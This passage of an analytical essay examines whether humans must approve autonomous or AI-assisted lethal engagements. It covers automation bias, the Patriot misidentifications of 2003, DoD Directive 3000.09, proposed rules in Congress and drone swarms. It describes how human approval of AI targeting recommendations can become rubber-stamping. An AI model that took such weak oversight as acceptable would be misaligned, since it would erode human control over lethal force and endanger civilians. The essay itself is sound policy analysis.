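By the same figures, when the gunner and the algorithm disagree, the algorithm is right about 95 percent of the time. A gunner who learned this from experience would sensibly begin to defer to it, and then the 12 mistakes would come back. So if Murray's numbers were right, a human who only repeats the identification would be a weak safeguard. The person can add more by judging what a vehicle classifier doesn't assess, such as whether the crew is surrendering or whether there is a family in the house behind the tank, but those judgments take time.

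### Automation bias and the time to object

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. It can also make people miss dangers that the machine has not flagged. According to Breaking Defense's report on Murray's speech, the hard part is getting soldiers to trust AI enough to use it, but not so much that they mindlessly click "okay" every time.

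This worry reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when witnesses at a hearing said human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about software that advises as well as weapons that choose their own targets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), the notice for a House hearing that day on the same subject, lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch and a researcher in applied ethics. The testimony was expert opinion, and an experiment on people who approve AI recommendations would be better evidence.

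Research on AI-assisted targeting supports part of their argument. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with AI that only supports targeting decisions and found that both affect the human role in those decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI to help choose targets, decide on the kind of force and judge how much weight to give likely civilian harm. That last judgment is one of the main things a human approver is supposed to add, and an approver who also gets it from software may have little to check it against.

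The United States now uses such tools in war. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is "rubber-stamping". Over a 12-hour shift, that pace allows 43 seconds for each. Murray's chain at Yuma, from sensor to shooter, took less than 30 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because an officer handling one mission is fresher than one handling the nine-hundredth, and may have been watching the target for an hour before the timing began. But an approver who knows nothing about the target until Firestorm recommends it would have even less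 time than the one the Center describes as rubber-stamping.

Combat records could show how often people reject an AI recommendation and how often they should have, but only if someone keeps them. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. In November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask defense officials about how they use AI for targeting and what protects civilians from its mistakes.

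## Where others disagree with Murray's line

Many readers saw only part of what Murray said in April 2021. Will Knight's article in Wired that May, "The Pentagon Inches Toward Letting AI Control Weapons", quoted his questions about engaging 100 drones and about whether a human in the loop was necessary, but left out his statement that a lethal effect on a person needs a human in the decision. The article opened with a 2020 Pentagon research exercise near Seattle in which drones and wheeled robots hunted for simulated terrorists, and some of the machines chose to attack beacons that stood for enemy fighters, so a reader could easily have thought Murray was discussing machines that hunt people.

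Later commentary presented Murray as an advocate of autonomous weapons. *Marks*, a May 2021 Mind Matters article about the engineer Robert Marks, took his questions from Wired and introduced him as a general who "encourages AI autonomous weapons".

The arguments below concern the same issue as Murray's and often conflict with his position, but most of them are not replies to him. Knight's article put Murray's questions alongside comments from Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, and Max Tegmark, who wants them banned, but neither man mentioned Murray there. Marks did mention him, but only to recall that the general had visited Marks's laboratory at Baylor University and cared more about practical results than about how many papers a professor had published.

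### Must a person choose each target?

Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, thought the discussion had to get beyond whether a human is in the loop. He asked whether a person who decides to engage a swarm of enemy drones must also select each drone. He didn't answer the question in Knight's article. Murray's January remark about a human making "that first decision" suggests that Murray's answer was no.

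Marks also thinks individual selection is unnecessary, at least when two swarms fight each other. Each drone may have to react within milliseconds, faster than any person can, and Marks compares the two sides to teams of gunfighters in which the faster draw wins. He thinks the danger depends on whether a weapon does what its designers intended "and no more", and he relies on careful design, extensive testing and expert users to ensure that it does. His argument from speed fits Murray's case well, because both sides are machines. But speed doesn't help if a weapon picks the wrong target, so Marks's case depends heavily on the testing.

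In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic goes further than Murray did. She compares two operators. One picks out a single person who is wearing an enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base. The other marks out an area and tells a weapon to attack anyone in it who fits that description. If the evidence is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between the two. She would have a human confirm each target wherever that makes the system safer, but she doubts there is a moral reason to do so where it doesn't.

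Her example involves human targets, so if she is right, Murray's line between machines and people loses much of its basis. To defend it, he would need a reason for treating people differently that doesn't depend on accuracy. He called decisions about human life "clearly in the human domain", but that only restates his line.

Davidovic also doubts that approving each target gives people much control. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting a correct recommendation because the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't, the developers may remove that object from the display. The operators then accept the recommendation, and the system becomes more accurate in tests, but partly because its designers have made the operators more likely to agree.

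The best argument for having a person approve each shot is that it can stop a mistake from spreading. If the software has labeled a group of friendly drones as hostile, a single approval for the group could destroy all of them, while a person approving shots one at a time might notice the mistake after the first. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) points out that this kind of error is more likely with machine learning than with the rule-based software in older defenses such as Patriot. A trained model can give confident wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions without warning the operator. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany.

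Davidovic describes an experimental system with closer human control, the Pentagon's CODE program. A person tells a group of aircraft where to search, confirms each target they find, and then authorizes the attack. This is practical when the aircraft find a few targets over an hour, but one operator couldn't do it for Murray's 100 drones. The case for individual control is therefore much stronger for attacks on people or vehicles than for defense against a swarm.

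### Can a weapon tell machines from people?

Murray's line works only if somebody can tell which side of it a target falls on. The best-known failures to tell happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait from a mission, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

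The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

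Both sides of the argument can use this case. It supports Murray's critics because software mistook a jet with two men aboard for an unmanned weapon, and his line fails if software makes that error. But a human crew decided to fire on the Tornado, and they got it wrong even though they had 60 times as long as one operator would have for each of Murray's drones at the slowest speed considered earlier. Requiring human approval is a weak protection when the approver sees only the machine's mistaken label.

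Defenders of automatic fire can reply that it is easier to tell a small drone from a crewed aircraft than a missile from a fast jet, since a quadcopter is far smaller than a helicopter. A commander could limit the weapon to small, slow objects at low altitude and close that airspace to friendly pilots. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, offers a similar rule of thumb in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), writing that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well. The reply is convincing for quadcopters over a closed airfield, but less so for larger attack drones, some of which fly about as fast as a light airplane.

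Even correctly identifying a drone doesn't protect people on the ground. Bullets that miss it fall back to earth, as do pieces of any drone they hit, possibly with a live warhead. Casey (2025), an Army major who proposes automatic machine guns on vehicles in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, notes that the Army has no .50-caliber ammunition that bursts in the air. In the fictional battle that opens his article, one tank's gun doesn't fire because its computer has information that friendly vehicles are in front of it. The computer would have information about a family in a farmhouse only if a sensor or a person had supplied it.

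Murray's wording doesn't settle what to do about the farmhouse. If "a lethal effect" includes the foreseeable death of a bystander, a human would have to take part in many decisions to shoot at drones over a town. If it covers only the intended target, the weapon could fire by itself and kill bystanders without crossing his line. A defender of the narrower reading can fairly answer that holding fire may also kill people, because the drone then reaches its target. Commanders can also choose safe directions of fire before an attack, though a city under drone attack may have none.

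### What does policy require?

Murray called his position well within existing policy, and an article he published in 2021 described requiring a human decision as Army policy, though it cited a book for this. Early that year, Col. Marc Pelini said that the military had no authority to take humans out of the loop. DefenceTalk's *US DoD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) reports his explanation that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". That requirement is looser than it first sounds, because a person who approves an attack on a whole swarm could meet it.

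Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, says the directive does not require a "human in the loop". That phrase doesn't appear in it, and he says the omission was intentional. The central sentence of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in force when Murray and Pelini spoke, has almost the same sentence.

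The 2012 directive also had an exception that closely matches Murray's view of drone swarms. Supervised weapons could select and engage targets on their own to defend a crewed base or vehicle against a saturation attack, as long as they did not select humans as targets. Horowitz says that under the 2023 version, defenses of bases and ships are still exempt from the two extra reviews by senior officials that some other autonomous weapons need.

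So Murray was right about the first half of his line. The second half was stricter than the directive, which bans no type of autonomous weapon, not even one that selects people as targets. Such a weapon would need senior approval and would have to pass the same legal and technical tests as others. Pelini's statement is harder to reconcile with the directive. He may have been describing the rules of engagement, which can be stricter and which DefenceTalk's article also mentions.

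Horowitz would put the human decision earlier than Murray's experiments did. He imagines a commander sending a future robotic aircraft to find enemy bombers and fire missiles at them without further approval. The commander would remain responsible. The bombers have people aboard, but the mission might still satisfy Murray's wording because the commander ordered the attack. Horowitz would drop the language of loops because he thinks it implies constant supervision that even many ordinary weapons don't receive.

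His critics object mainly to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level suits every weapon. Flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both ship defenses and robotic tanks, but it also means the directive can't resolve the dispute over swarms, since officers could disagree about whether a single approval for 100 drones is appropriate. The 2023 revision did little to change this. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

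The rules may be about to change, or may already have changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But in July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as part of the directive. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update.

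Trump's order to update the directive does not mention human judgment. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are consistent with the rest of the memorandum, under which they should be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a supervisor and a stop button could meet that definition even if no one approved its shots.

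Another proposal would affect the half of Murray's argument in which AI advises and a human fires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Firestorm did part of that work at Yuma. If the Pentagon adopted this view, it would have to examine how such software chooses targets, even when a person fires the weapon.

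### Should the law set the limit?

Tegmark, an MIT professor who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stigmatize and ban autonomous weapons as they did biological weapons. He told Knight that lethal weapons "cheap enough that every terrorist can afford them" are not in America's interest. He worries about what happens once the technology spreads, which doesn't depend on an operator's reaction time. Terrorists are unlikely to use a gun that protects an airfield, but someone might copy its recognition software into an attack drone.

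The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory group that Congress created, advised the United States in 2021 to resist calls for an international ban. It doubted that Russia or China would comply and thought properly tested weapons could be lawful if a human authorized their use. Tegmark called the commission's opposition to a ban a strategic mistake. The commission's point about compliance is strongest for defenses like Murray's, because a country that gave them up would be exposed to any enemy that kept its swarms. Tegmark has a better case on small weapons that hunt people, since a ban might keep them scarce even if some governments cheated.

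Human Rights Watch supports a draft treaty that would ban and regulate autonomous weapons. It argues that machines struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, can't read subtle signs of what a person intends, and are so opaque that it would be hard to hold an operator or developer responsible. The first two objections matter much less when a weapon fires at drones over an empty range, and Murray wanted a human decision where they matter most. His disagreement with Human Rights Watch may therefore be narrower than his reputation suggests, though he never proposed a treaty. Human Rights Watch also doesn't trust the Pentagon to keep meaningful safeguards on its own. It cites the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to reject Anthropic's ban on using its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens.

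In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, a more modest measure than a ban. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI wants the minimum to prevent rubber-stamping.

The exemption probably covers Murray's swarm. Without it, the effect would depend on what counts as one engagement. One operator couldn't give every drone five seconds, but five seconds for the swarm as a whole would hardly delay the defense. As a safeguard for people, five seconds gives the operator time to press a button but very little time to find out whether there are civilians in a building.

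Murray had asked lawmakers to hold this debate, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop them. The military would have to record how the weapons select targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

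NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't say what human judgment would look like. The bill would therefore leave Scharre's question open. The requirement for a way to stop the weapon has a similar gap, because a stop button could satisfy it even if nobody had time to press it. The records may be more useful, since they could show how often automatic defenses misidentify targets. But the bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

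### Have the swarms arrived?

In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (August 2025), Bates and Quick reported that they had interviewed at least a hundred specialists and had seen no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. A swarm in the strict sense coordinates itself without a central controller. Its drones would share one picture of the battle, divide the targets among themselves, and keep doing so after losing some drones. Bates and Quick therefore don't count 100 drones under one operator, or drones that follow a leader. Emma Bates, who used to work at Army Futures Command, runs a startup that sells software for this kind of coordination, so she has a commercial interest in saying that existing products fall short.

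Murray's argument does not depend on the drones being a true swarm, because one hundred drones that arrive together leave an operator just as little time whether or not they coordinate. A true swarm would also be harder to defend against, because the drones could change their plan after each loss, and an order of fire that a person approved ten seconds earlier might already be out of date.

Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that some recent incursions over military and other sensitive sites reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed in the air for long periods, raising fears of spying. These incidents are evidence that groups of drones can reach American bases, but not that the drones coordinated without a controller or that a defense run by humans failed against a mass attack.

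The Pentagon has responded by speeding up its approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. A corrected version in November required them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Vincent's accounts of the two memos don't mention letting weapons fire by themselves. The memos could still affect how cautious officials are about automatic weapons, because an official who holds one back for more safety testing now has to record the delay, and those tests should reveal any tendency to misidentify aircraft.

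The Army's ordinary vehicle weapons were still far from automatic at the end of 2025. Casey writes that a crew member must directly control the Army's remotely operated gun mounts, and that even a skilled gunner would struggle against dozens of drones flying at 10 to 50 miles per hour. He wants the guns to find and destroy drones by themselves, with a human on the loop.

A scene in Casey's fictional battle, which he wrote to show the system working, suggests how thin that supervision could be. A sergeant hears a warning tone and sees his machine gun swing toward some drones. He can press a button to take control, but he never does. He wonders whether the drones are friendly and isn't sure what to do, then works out from a map that they are in the wrong place for friendly drones. The computer then marks them as a threat, and the gun fires "a heartbeat later".
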